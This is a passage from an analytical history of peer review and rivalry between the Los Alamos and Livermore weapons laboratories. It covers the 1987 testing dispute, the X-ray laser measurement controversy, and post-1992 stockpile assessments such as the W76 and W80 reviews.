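In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Batzel to let Kidder study the matter with access to the laboratory's records. Batzel agreed, but had George Miller, who ran Livermore's defence programmes, prepare a separate report. The laboratory produced both reports in October 1987, and they disagreed. Kidder's, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), found that the problems with 14 designs since 1958 had "little if any relevance" to the current stockpile. Miller and his co-authors replied that no weapon was thoroughly tested, since nobody could test a warhead in every condition it might meet.

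Much of the disagreement is about what "thoroughly tested" means, and the later cases help settle it more than the early ones do. Miller and colleagues cite Los Alamos's W80, a cruise missile warhead that gave only a small fraction of its expected yield in a low-temperature test. Non-nuclear experiments had not revealed the problem. But Los Alamos ran that test just before deployment and fixed the design, so the case fits Kidder's view that good testing beforehand can keep bad warheads out of the stockpile.

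Livermore's W84, another cruise missile warhead, is harder for Kidder to explain. After a year in service, one gave a lower yield than expected in a test. Livermore had made several small changes between the last development version and the production version, and had thought each one harmless. The known changes did not account for the shortfall, which Miller and colleagues still could not explain in 1987. The W68, the warhead for the Poseidon missile, had also given a lower yield than expected after Livermore rebuilt it with a more stable explosive. Its yield was still acceptable, which supports Kidder's case. But the designers had predicted the result wrongly, and they used it to justify strict maintenance rules that the Navy wanted to relax.

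A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Weinberger Scored on Testing*, overstates Kidder's case by claiming that the often-quoted figure of one-third of designs with problems applies only to warheads introduced during the 1958 to 1961 testing pause. But at least five of the fifteen warheads on Miller's list entered the stockpile in 1968 or later.

Kidder has the better argument about the 1960s, since the worst failures followed a period when the laboratories could not test, but Miller's group is more convincing about production, where a test could reveal a difference that designers had not known to look for. The group also warned that without testing, designers' judgement would start to decay in as little as three to five years. The United States has not exploded a warhead since 1992, so no later test has settled the dispute. It continued after testing ended, and the 1997 record of the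 U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267* reprints the Miller report.

Competition between the laboratories did little to settle this question, because a ban would have stopped both from testing. Von Hippel says the laboratories argued together against a ban. The sharpest criticism came from a dissenter inside Livermore, who wrote his full study only after Congress requested it.

### Livermore's objection to the W88

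Livermore reviewed the W88, the warhead that its rival Los Alamos designed for the Trident II submarine missile. Washington Monthly says that near the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists judged the design unsafe and advised against building it. Los Alamos took this as an insult. The magazine says Livermore turned out to be wrong, but does not explain why its scientists thought the design was unsafe or who disproved them.

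Official concerns about the W88 became public in 1990. In February the directors of the design laboratories raised questions with a House panel about the safety of several warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that the W88 was among the weapons in question at a Senate hearing in May. Energy Department investigators had reportedly found that if the missile's propellant caught fire, the warhead could scatter radioactive material or detonate. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88 was safe when properly deployed and met all current standards.

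Kidder (1991) explains the safety concern in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. A Trident II missile carries up to eight warheads packed around its third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate, and the W88 does not use the newer type of explosive that resists fire and impact. Kidder graded warheads from A to D by their safety features. He gave a C to both the W88 and the W76, an older Los Alamos warhead, and noted that far more W76s were already on submarines.

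The House had meanwhile set up a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford and including John Foster, a former director of Livermore. On the panel's recommendation, the Navy began attaching warheads to Trident missiles only after the missiles were in their launch tubes, so that an accident during loading could not set off the warheads. The W88 stayed in service.

Washington Monthly's word "wrongly" is therefore too simple. If Livermore meant that the W88 failed the official standards, Cheney's statement contradicts that claim, and Kidder knew of no serious accident with a submarine missile. But if Livermore meant that a safer design was available and that the arrangement on the missile was risky, Kidder and the Drell panel largely agreed. The Navy also changed its procedure, though no public account shows that the Livermore review prompted the change.

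Livermore had an interest in the outcome because it had lost the competition for the W88. One of the replacements Kidder suggested was the W87, a Livermore warhead with an A grade. Kidder also called attention to the W76, which counts somewhat in his favour because it made the Navy's problem much larger than a quarrel over one contract. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the most politically sensitive fault of the period was in a Livermore design, the W79 artillery shell. The directors of all three laboratories also agreed that a short-range missile with a Los Alamos warhead should be taken off bombers on alert.

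### The arms race

The most serious charge against the rivalry is that it produced weapons the country did not need. Philosophy of Science Portal reposted a New York Times article on Livermore's history under a headline saying its scientists had "spurred the weapons race". In *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, Norris, Cochran and Arkin count some 60,000 American warheads in 71 types over about 40 years, an average of four a day. A laboratory could create demand as well as meet it, as when Teller promised the Navy more at Nobska than anyone had shown to be possible. Opposition to a test ban can be read the same way, because laboratories that depend on weapons design have a reason to keep testing. In *Eternal Hunger*, a student paper, Zupo extends the charge to Livermore's part in the current arms race.

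Defenders of the rivalry reply that it gave the United States a better deterrent sooner. Washington Monthly attributes this view to historians, but its example is the speed of the hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos exploded only two months after Livermore opened. Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, is a better example. Missiles on submarines are hard to find and destroy, so a government that has them is under less pressure to fire first in a crisis. The National Academies say competition also produced safety features, including the explosive that is less likely to detonate in an accident.

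There is also evidence that the armed forces could refuse what the laboratories offered. According to a separate National Academies study, designers in the 1960s and 1970s explored weapons with tailored effects, such as extra neutrons or less lingering radiation. None won lasting support from the military. The number of warheads also peaked in the late 1960s and then fell, although the laboratories kept competing for another two decades.

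Rivalry probably affected the kinds of warhead the country built more than the number. The services and the President decided how many to build, with the Soviet Union in mind. But a new kind of warhead could change what the services asked for, as the W47 did, and the two laboratories had good reason to keep inventing new kinds because they were looking for work.

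## The X-ray laser: a Livermore claim tested by Los Alamos

The National Academies committee describes the X-ray laser in a single sentence, as a "famous case" of review between the laboratories. It says that Livermore developed and began testing a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and that Los Alamos showed the concept was infeasible. This credits Los Alamos with more than other public sources support. Los Alamos helped to show that Livermore's measurements were unreliable, but scientists at Livermore raised the same doubt, and most of the evidence against the weapon came from Livermore's own later tests.

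### What Livermore claimed

A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash of X-rays. In the 1970s two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, thought of using that flash to power a laser, which would send some of the energy out in a narrow beam. According to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*, a magazine reported in February 1981 on a weapon in which a single bomb in space would power about 50 thin laser rods, each aimed at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

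One explosion might therefore disable dozens of warheads. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and the resulting research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Teller wanted the X-ray laser at the centre of it. Reagan supported the research but resisted putting nuclear weapons in space. The laser mattered to the programme even if the United States never built one, because a Soviet version could attack American satellites. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that the final design of the missile defence could depend on whether such a laser was feasible.

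Even a working laser would be useless as a weapon unless its beam was extremely bright, and narrow enough to stay bright over a great distance. The beam was difficult to measure because the instruments had only a tiny fraction of a second to record it beside a nuclear explosion. The instruments failed in two of Livermore's first four experiments, in September 1978 and March 1983. The other two experiments, in November 1980 and on 16 December 1983, appeared to succeed.

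### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

Six days after the December 1983 test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the research, drafted a correction. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative", meaning a looser match, and to say that the laser was not ready for engineering and had no established military use. Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

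A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described Super-Excalibur, a much brighter successor to the original design, Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory, and Livermore had not tested it in a nuclear explosion. In another draft letter, Woodruff called a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely". He also thought that Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness by the end of the century without more money. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, this time because it discussed budgets, which Batzel said should go through the Energy Department.

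Woodruff put his case in person to Keyworth in February 1984 and to Nitze, for about two hours, in February 1985, though he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never reached McFarlane or CIA director William Casey, whom Wood briefed in April 1985.

Woodruff's statements were not always more cautious than Teller's. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and others, he wrote that two of the three quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", but added that nobody could judge the laser's potential as a weapon without more experiments. His objection to Teller's second set of letters was stronger, because Teller described the effects of a weapon that existed only in calculations. But Woodruff did not question the measuring instruments in either of his drafts, as GAO describes them. His dissent gave some officials a more sober view of the programme but did not expose the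 error in its data.

### The fault in the measurements

Later histories credit a Livermore physicist, George Maenchen, with spotting the problem soon after the December 1983 test. Livermore judged the beam's brightness by the signal from reflectors that the beam struck. The explosion could also heat the reflectors and make them glow, so part of the signal might have come from the reflectors themselves, and without a separate calibration nobody could tell how much came from the laser. In August 1984 Los Alamos used a different method on one of its own nuclear tests and found little or no sign of a laser. After Livermore's next test, Cottage, in March 1985, Los Alamos physicists raised the calibration problem again and confirmed it in another experiment.

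Meanwhile, Teller was telling people that Cottage had gone well. The journalist Robert Scheer recalls in the Los Angeles Times piece *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?* that he ran into Teller at San Jose airport two weeks after the test and found him "brimming with good news". Wood's briefing to Casey that month also relied on test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Livermore presented its results to the Strategic Defense Initiative office in June 1985 and gave another briefing with revised figures in July.

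Contemporary sources disagree about which laboratory first identified the measurement problem. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'* (November 1985) says Los Alamos scientists had warned of a serious design flaw in the measuring device and that an internal Livermore review agreed. But GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) says Livermore's own scientists raised the question through their analysis. It found no "design flaw" as such, though it could not explain why in an unclassified report, and it accepted the Energy Department's account that the intense laser pulse had interacted with the measuring device. Under either explanation, the power Livermore had reported was unreliable.

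It is also unclear how far the criticism went. GAO interviewed the reviewers and critics named in the newspaper's original story, and none of them doubted that Livermore had produced some laser action. But the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that leading government scientists, many of them supporters of missile defence, doubted that the programme had ever produced a usable X-ray laser. The two reports are compatible if these scientists mainly doubted that the laser was usable. Later histories describe Los Alamos's August 1984 result as a more serious challenge, because it cast doubt on whether there was a laser at all.

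### Livermore goes ahead

Livermore's next test, Goldstone, would cost $30 million. Critics wanted the laboratory to wait six months to a year for a new measuring device, but its managers refused. Thirty members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to postpone the test until Livermore had corrected the technical problems (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*). The Pentagon replied that there was "no reason to postpone" it (Los Angeles Times, *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*).

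Livermore had reconfigured some of its equipment by then, and GAO later agreed that a delay was unnecessary. The Goldstone test, on 28 December 1985, showed that the beam was less bright than Livermore had thought. The result supports the managers' decision to go ahead, since the test that critics wanted to postpone produced a better measurement. Later histories put the beam at no more than a tenth of the brightness that theory required. Attempts to focus it also failed. A test in September 1986 seemed to have solved the problem, but another in April 1987 showed that the improvement was not real.

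Livermore took about 19 months to correct its figures, from the December 1983 test to the July 1985 briefing, and two years to get the better measurement from Goldstone. The Los Angeles Times editorial put Livermore's spending on the laser at more than $100 million a year, which suggests a total of $150 million to $200 million over 19 to 24 months. This is a rough estimate, because the budget was secret and was probably smaller in 1984. Livermore would also have spent much of the money even with accurate instruments.

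The correction did not slow the funding. For fiscal year 1986 the Defense Department gave Livermore $20 million for the laser on top of its Energy Department budget, and it proposed transferring another $62 million to the three laboratories, most of it to Livermore. Later histories say the budget peaked in 1987 and the government stopped developing the laser as a weapon in 1988, more than two years after Goldstone. Underground experiments continued, but the Energy Department cancelled the last scheduled test in July 1992 because a new policy limited nuclear tests to improving safety and reliability, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992).

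### Outside investigations

Woodruff asked for reassignment in October 1985, just after *Science* magazine reported on the laser's problems. In the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*, Batzel says the move had "absolutely nothing to do with" the events in the *Science* article. Woodruff's account became public two years later in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). He said that staying in the post would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements, and that after he left it, Batzel downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no visible assignments.

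Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California in April 1987. The Energy Department asked George Dacey and John Foster to look into his allegations. Neither was much of an outsider, since Dacey had been president of Sandia and Foster had been director of Livermore. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves and not for the laboratory. Officials who had heard Teller and Wood told Foster that they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel was within his authority when he asked Woodruff not to put his objections in writing. Woodruff called the inquiry "a quick, perfunctory look-see".

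Someone then anonymously sent the grievance letter to a group of scientists who largely opposed the missile defence programme, and the group made it public that October. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quotes the secretary, John Herrington, as saying the dispute should be "fought out inside the lab". George Brown, a California congressman, asked the GAO to investigate.

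GAO's 1988 report found that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's, resembled most of the statements by Teller and Wood that he had objected to. But GAO only compared the two sets of statements and did not judge whether either was correct. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about that. *National Lab Briefs* (The Scientist, 1989) reported that GAO stood by its findings after a congressman called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. GAO did establish who had told officials what, and that Batzel had discouraged written corrections. Livermore had corrected its figures three years before the report.

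A study by the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association, did more to answer the technical question. Its panel spent 18 months studying lasers and particle beams for missile defence and reported in April 1987. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the panel thought it would take at least a decade of research just to learn whether such weapons were feasible. Only Wood and Gregory Canavan, a scientist at Los Alamos, challenged the report on technical grounds.

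Canavan was only one scientist, and Los Alamos as a whole had an interest in the wider programme. Its staff had helped to write a May 1984 plan which estimated that the laser could reach Excalibur's brightness in the foreseeable future, and it was due a share of the missile defence money. Los Alamos therefore had reason to criticise Livermore's laser but not to question whether the country needed beam weapons.

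### The defence of Teller and Livermore

Teller told GAO that his 1983 letter was meant to report that the laser had worked. As a theorist, he thought this settled the science and left only engineering. His letters about Super-Excalibur contained qualifications, such as "in principle" and "considerable luck", and Batzel said nothing in them broke the laws of physics. Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible. But possibility is a weak defence of a letter to an arms negotiator, who needed to know how likely the weapon was. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told GAO in 1988 that even the original laser was still not ready for engineering.

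Livermore has a better case that it built a laser. Nilsen (2002), in *Reminiscing about the early years of the X-ray laser*, says that the laboratory demonstrated the first X-ray laser in the early 1980s and that Soviet scientists reported success with their own nuclear-driven lasers in 1987. Nilsen worked at Livermore, but later histories name him as the author of the critical internal review of June 1985, so he knew the weaknesses of the data. He lists computer codes, X-ray optics and new materials among the programme's lasting benefits. Hecht thinks the claim to the first X-ray laser is reasonable, though the results may never be published openly. If Nilsen and Hecht are right, the National Academies' word "infeasible" describes the proposed weapon better than the laser.

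### Would Livermore have corrected the error alone?

Livermore would probably have found the error without Los Alamos. Maenchen seems to have seen it first, the internal review reached the same conclusion, and GAO credited Livermore's analysts. It is less clear that Livermore would have acted on it as soon. Woodruff deferred to Batzel before writing to Washington and ended up out of his job. Scientists at Los Alamos did not answer to Batzel, and they could check the readings with different equipment on tests that Livermore did not control.

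This may have shortened the delay by months, but probably not by years. Los Alamos could not make Livermore postpone Goldstone, and Goldstone would have revealed the weaker beam if Livermore had fixed its instruments. The revised figures reached the Strategic Defense Initiative office in July 1985, four months before the Los Angeles Times story, so public pressure cannot explain that correction. Criticism from Los Alamos or the review at Livermore could explain it, but the two came too close together to separate their effects. Los Alamos's most distinctive contribution was an independent measurement, which required a nuclear test.

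## Checking existing warheads after testing stopped: the W76, the W80 and plutonium

Los Alamos could check Livermore's claims about the X-ray laser because it had nuclear tests of its own to measure. After 1992 neither laboratory had nuclear tests to measure or a new warhead to design, so the government had to decide whether it still needed both laboratories.

### The Galvin task force and the decision to keep Livermore

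Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Energy Secretary, asked a task force to consider the future of her department's laboratories. Its chairman was Robert Galvin, a former head of the electronics company Motorola. In February 1995 the task force proposed that Livermore hand over its warhead work to Los Alamos within about five years and concentrate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It thought the weapons laboratories duplicated each other's work most in weapons design, and noted that Livermore supported only four of the eleven designs in the stockpile.

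The task force accepted that an ageing stockpile would always need independent assessment. It wanted Livermore to go on providing this for several years while the department developed other arrangements. But it thought there were many ways to get peer review, and that the need for it did not by itself justify a second design laboratory. However, if Livermore had stopped looking after warheads, its staff would gradually have lost the skill that made their assessments of Los Alamos warheads useful.

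O'Leary was at first "favorably disposed" to the plan, according to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. In May 1995 the Department of Energy still said it would carry out most of the task force's recommendations. In August Clinton announced he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, and on 25 September he decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, called their "continued vitality" essential to confidence in the stockpile.

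O'Leary gave two reasons for changing her mind. The first was that merging the weapons work would save just under $50 million a year, little more than 1 per cent of the roughly $4 billion the President had requested for stockpile stewardship. The second was that the Defense Department, which she called "our major customer", was not comfortable without a reviewer independent of Los Alamos, a role Livermore would fill. Her remarks appear in *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (AIP's FYI, 1995), a report by a science policy news service.

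A White House review of federal laboratories found that experts disagreed about how many weapons laboratories the country needed. It cited a University of California advisory panel, which wanted to keep three for about ten years because the science of judging warheads without tests was "not yet well developed". The university ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, so its panel was not neutral. Both laboratories are still open thirty years later, though the panel argued only for a temporary arrangement.

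Politics certainly played a part. In February 1995 the Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists* listed the future of the California economy among the forces in the debate. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said the decision had to do "more with politics than with science or defense". Galvin called it a judgement call. Clinton's statement suggests another pressure. He said he had been able to seek a test ban because the laboratory directors assured him that stewardship would work, and closing one of their weapons programmes six weeks later would have been awkward.

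The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation critical of the laboratories, went further in the 1990s, arguing that review between Los Alamos and Livermore was "more about the mutual protection of programs and funding" than about objective criticism, and that Livermore's weapons work should move to Los Alamos. The X-ray laser dispute only partly supports this view, because Los Alamos criticised Livermore's measurements but did not question the need for beam weapons. The Defense Department's reason for keeping both laboratories is the most persuasive on record, because the department would have to rely on the warheads and did not run either laboratory.

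### Two teams re-examine the W76

The W76, a Los Alamos warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles, was the first to go through dual revalidation. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Systems Sustainment Programs* (1997) describes this as a joint process of the Defense and Energy departments. It was meant to establish whether warheads that would have to stay in service longer than their designers had planned could still meet their original requirements for safety, performance and reliability, both in ordinary storage and handling and under the conditions of an attack.

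One team came from Livermore and Sandia's California branch, the other from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque headquarters. Each had to study the warhead's design, its test history and the inspection records for stored weapons. The National Academies say this called for true peer expertise and was intellectually and technically competitive. Los Alamos had designed the warhead, so its team was judging its own laboratory's work, and the Livermore team had to learn the weapon from its records.

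The teams ran three-dimensional computer models of the nuclear explosive package and of the body that carries it back through the atmosphere, and compared the results with data from the warhead's development. They also drew on new experiments, including tests with conventional explosives. People had to recover old test data before it was lost, and that recovery may have been as valuable as the verdict on the warhead. The Pentagon posted two officers to each design laboratory to join the work, partly so that the armed forces would have people who understood the process.

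The teams were less independent on the non-nuclear parts, because both still relied on Sandia's component specialists in Albuquerque. If those specialists had misunderstood how a part aged, both teams could have repeated the mistake.

The exercise's end date is uncertain. The National Academies date it to 1996 and 1997 but also call it a multiyear effort. In May 1997 the Pentagon described it as still under way, with significant modelling and testing, so it may well have continued after that year. The National Academies committee does not give the cost or list the faults that the teams found. It says the teams' task was to identify which parts needed changing when the government refurbished the W76, and that the experience helped to shape later refurbishments.

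The reviewers did not make the final decision on those changes. The Navy office in charge of submarine missiles had a considerable role in deciding how much of the W76 to refurbish. The committee also heard that the Air Force or Navy had not adopted solutions recommended in other reviews, perhaps because of the cost.

The Pentagon had expected to use the lessons of the W76 in dual revalidations of other warheads, but the government dropped the process in favour of smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome. At two years each, reviewing the eleven designs of 1995 one at a time would have taken until about 2018, and each review would have occupied two teams of designers, who were scarce. The independent assessment teams that now examine each warhead every year, which the U.S. Code calls "dual validation teams", are a lighter version of dual revalidation. They began only in 2008,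 and by then the W76 had become the subject of a public argument.

### The dispute of 2005

At a meeting in March 2004, nuclear weapons experts suggested that the W76 might be unreliable. The reporter John Fleck wrote about it in the Albuquerque Journal, and his articles prompted one letter defending the warhead and another, from Richard Morse, criticising it. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2005) traces the dispute to Fleck's articles.

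The debate over the W76 reached a national audience the following year, when the government was about to spend more than $2 billion on overhauling the warhead. *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad, 2005) reported that some weapons scientists believed the W76 had a fundamental design flaw. An overhaul might not fix such a flaw, because these programmes aimed to rebuild warheads as closely as possible to their original specifications (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2006).

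Officially, the entire stockpile was sound. The laboratory directors had certified every warhead type as safe and reliable each year since 1997, and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy had told the President that no test was needed. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that the secretaries had certified the stockpile for nine years without a nuclear test.

That record is a weak reply to the critics. A statement that every warhead is reliable does not address a specific claim about one of them, and the director responsible for the W76 ran the laboratory that had designed it. Dual revalidation could provide a better answer, because a Livermore team reviewed the warhead's design and test history, where evidence of a fundamental flaw should appear. But a reader without a clearance cannot tell whether the team considered the alleged flaw and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

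Secrecy only partly explains the dispute. Broad describes a debate among experts "inside and outside the government", so some of them presumably had access to classified information. Two teams had examined the W76 more thoroughly than any other warhead since testing ended, yet a few years later specialists still disagreed about whether it would work. The critics could have been mistaken. During the Cold War, the Navy could have asked for a nuclear test, which would have given both sides new evidence.

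### The W80 changes hands

In 2001 the government assigned Livermore to refurbish the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. During the Cold War the government had occasionally let one laboratory develop the other's design to even out their workloads. But the W80 was the first weapon whose continuing evaluation went to a laboratory that had not designed it.

Livermore first had to baseline the W80, which meant building its own computer model that reproduced the warhead's nuclear and non-nuclear test results accurately enough. This was difficult because a useful model had to account for the W80's failure in the low-temperature test as well as its successes.

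The project had features of both a peer review and a design competition, though the committee calls it neither. Livermore had to review the whole design because refurbishment might mean redesigning and remanufacturing parts of the nuclear explosive package. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times, and responsibility for the nuclear explosive package passed to Livermore.

This arrangement gave both laboratories better reasons to look for mistakes than they had in the 1960s. Unlike a reviewer, Livermore would have to answer for any fault it missed in the W80. Los Alamos knew the design better than anyone and would not be responsible for Livermore's changes, so it could criticise them freely. It had less reason to question its own original assumptions. The committee does not report any error that either laboratory found this way, so the case for the W80 transfer rests on the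 incentives rather than on a known correction.

Livermore has kept the role. The government chose to refurbish the W80 again for a new Air Force cruise missile, calling the new version the W80-4. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories reported that it had completed ground tests of the warhead and missile with Livermore and Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. Livermore has therefore had more than twenty years of practical work on a warhead its rival designed, which helps keep it qualified as a reviewer.

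### Two descriptions of plutonium

To simulate a warhead, a laboratory needs an equation of state for each important material, which relates the material's pressure, density and temperature. The program uses this equation to calculate pressure from density and temperature, and the pressure helps determine how the material moves in the next instant. The program repeats the calculation many times, so a small error in the equation can affect every later step.

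The laboratories long disagreed about this equation for plutonium. Experiments with nuclear materials are expensive, and the available data were not enough to show which approach was right. The laboratories also had to describe the metal's kinetics, meaning how its behaviour depends on the speed of deformation and the timescale. Two simulations of the same warhead could therefore disagree even if neither contained an arithmetic error.

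Comparing both approaches with the data was more useful than averaging the two answers or letting the senior laboratory decide. The scientists could see where to look from the disagreements between the models, then use the measurements to judge which laboratory was right. A single laboratory could also have compared its equation with the data, but it would have had less reason to doubt its model where it seemed to work well enough.

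The laboratories' account is credible because they admit that both approaches had been wrong in places. Each laboratory had used its approach for years, and its own reviewers had not settled the matter. The committee does not say how large the differences were or which laboratory had to change more.

Once two teams have corrected their models in response to each other's criticism, they will agree more often, partly because they have learned the same lessons. The next comparison between them is therefore less informative. Staff now move between the laboratories, and the Energy Department has encouraged them to share computer codes and methods of analysis. Some observers told the committee that this could compromise the laboratories' independence. The committee asked only that the directors watch who sat on review panels. That would help with personal loyalties, but reviewers who did not know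 each other would still be relying on a single model if they all used the same code.

### How plutonium ages

As plutonium undergoes radioactive decay, it damages its own structure and produces helium inside the metal. This ageing could affect a warhead's pit, its plutonium component, and so limit how long the warhead can stay in service. The disagreement between Los Alamos and Livermore about ageing was therefore important.

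Both laboratories adopted the suggestion of the person who had worked on nuclear fuel, although Los Alamos had its own specialists in the subject. They included Martz, who wrote *Without Testing* (2014) and had led a programme for closer surveillance of ageing weapons. The outsider contributed experience from a field where people had faced a related problem. The committee learned of the case in a general discussion with Livermore staff in November 2014, and its account does not name the person or describe the method. The case is good evidence that an outsider can help, but the account has too little detail to show how long the laboratories would have taken to think of the method themselves.

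Rivalry may still have mattered, even though neither laboratory had the best way to study ageing. The second laboratory kept the question open. If one laboratory's view had gone undisputed, there would have been less reason to ask for new ideas.

In 2006 NNSA announced that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances, had reviewed the laboratories' work and estimated that, considering only the ageing of plutonium, the minimum lifetime was more than 100 years for most types of warhead. Livermore reported in 2012 that it had found no unexpected effects in plutonium artificially aged to the equivalent of about 150 years. In 2019, however, JASON said that the laboratories had not given ageing studies enough priority, and it urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible.

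These statements concern slightly different questions. A plutonium sample can look sound after 150 years' worth of decay while the effect on a complete warhead remains uncertain, because scientists have to use simulations to estimate that effect from the sample. The 2019 advice can also be sensible even if the 2006 estimates are right, since a country that cannot make pits could not replace its old ones if the estimates turned out to be wrong.

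### What agreement between two models can show

If Los Alamos and Livermore simulate the same warhead with different codes and get the same answer, the answer probably does not come from a quirk of either code. There is no single best way to turn a physical theory into a computer program, and each way can distort the result, but two teams are unlikely to introduce the same distortion. Agreement also gives some support to the physics, provided that the teams modeled it differently.

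It reveals much less about anything the teams have in common. Both laboratories calibrate their models against the same test history, so they should agree about weapons in the condition in which they were tested. Warheads that are older than any tested example or contain replacement parts are harder to assess, because both models are extrapolating and can be wrong in the same direction. Both laboratories had already made the same mistake with the B43 bomb and the W45 warhead. The section "Why independent teams make the same mistakes" explains how much shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion.

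The National Academies committee concludes that the yearly independent assessments have increased confidence in the stockpile. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, George Miller likewise says that the United States has retained confidence in its weapons since 1992 without nuclear tests. His view is notable because he argued for continued testing in 1987, but he was writing for a laboratory that helps to run the programme. Experts can also become more confident either because their models have improved or because nothing has contradicted them.

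Two models also cannot show that a factory has built the weapon they describe. NNSA has worried that small changes in replacement parts will accumulate and reduce confidence in older warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*. Livermore's unexplained trouble with the W84 had been an early warning of this.

The W76 had a more basic production problem. When NNSA began refurbishing the warhead, the agency had trouble making Fogbank, a key material, and GAO found that it had not carried out its own plan for avoiding that difficulty. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the problem. Two teams of designers had studied the warhead in detail a decade earlier, but even a correct model of Fogbank would not have helped the factory make it.

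## The annual assessment of the stockpile without testing

Once a year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each sign a letter on the condition of the warheads they are responsible for. They have to say whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to explode one to be sure. President Clinton ordered the first of these yearly reports in 1995.

### From certification to assessment

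Clinton gave the order on 11 August 1995, when he announced that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the order and what grew out of it from Los Alamos's point of view. Clinton attached six "safeguards" to the ban, including stockpile stewardship and a promise to keep the laboratories good enough to attract and retain scientists. Under Safeguard F, the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify high confidence in a warhead type they considered critical.

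Each year, before reporting to the President, the secretaries would consult the laboratory directors, the head of US Strategic Command (which is responsible for using the nuclear forces), and the Nuclear Weapons Council (a joint body of the two departments). They therefore did not have to wait for a crisis to ask for advice. The council wrote the first procedures in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but President Bush decided in 2001 to keep the reports.

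Clinton called this a "certification" requirement, but the laboratories now call it an assessment because a director certifies a warhead type only once, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). To certify it, the director establishes that it meets its military characteristics, can survive the conditions between storage and target, and fits its missile or aircraft. The certification lasts until the government withdraws it or retires the weapon. In the yearly assessment, the laboratories check whether the warhead still meets its original standards.

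The new word also describes a different burden of proof. To certify a new warhead, a laboratory has to show that it works. In the yearly assessment, an old warhead keeps its certification unless someone finds a reason to doubt it. This is sensible for designs with a test history, since no laboratory could prove every warhead again each year without nuclear tests. But the result depends heavily on how hard people look for reasons to doubt.

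### What Congress added

Congress wrote the yearly assessment into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2003. Each laboratory director and the head of Strategic Command must say whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test. They must also name tests that are unnecessary but might be useful, and say how ready the country is to carry them out. The same act required red teams. The provision was long known as 50 U.S.C. 2525, and a 2026 copy of the code shows it as 10 U.S.C. 6117.

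The directors and NNSA started the independent assessment teams in 2008, and the defence act for fiscal year 2010 authorised them. The act gives each team access to the inspection records and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile. Each team must use the data in its own calculations and pursue its own experiments.

Congress made only the red teams compulsory. The head of each laboratory "shall" use a red team, but NNSA "may" set up a team from the rival laboratory. A future administrator could therefore end the independent assessments without breaking the law. The risk is plausible because the government gave up dual revalidation, the more thorough review of the 1990s, after using it on only one warhead.

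In the act for fiscal year 2014, Congress told the directors to also summarise their "significant finding investigations". A laboratory opens one when it discovers a defect from design, manufacture or age that might affect a weapon's safety or performance. Readers in Washington can then compare the director's overall verdict with a list of known problems.

### One year at Los Alamos

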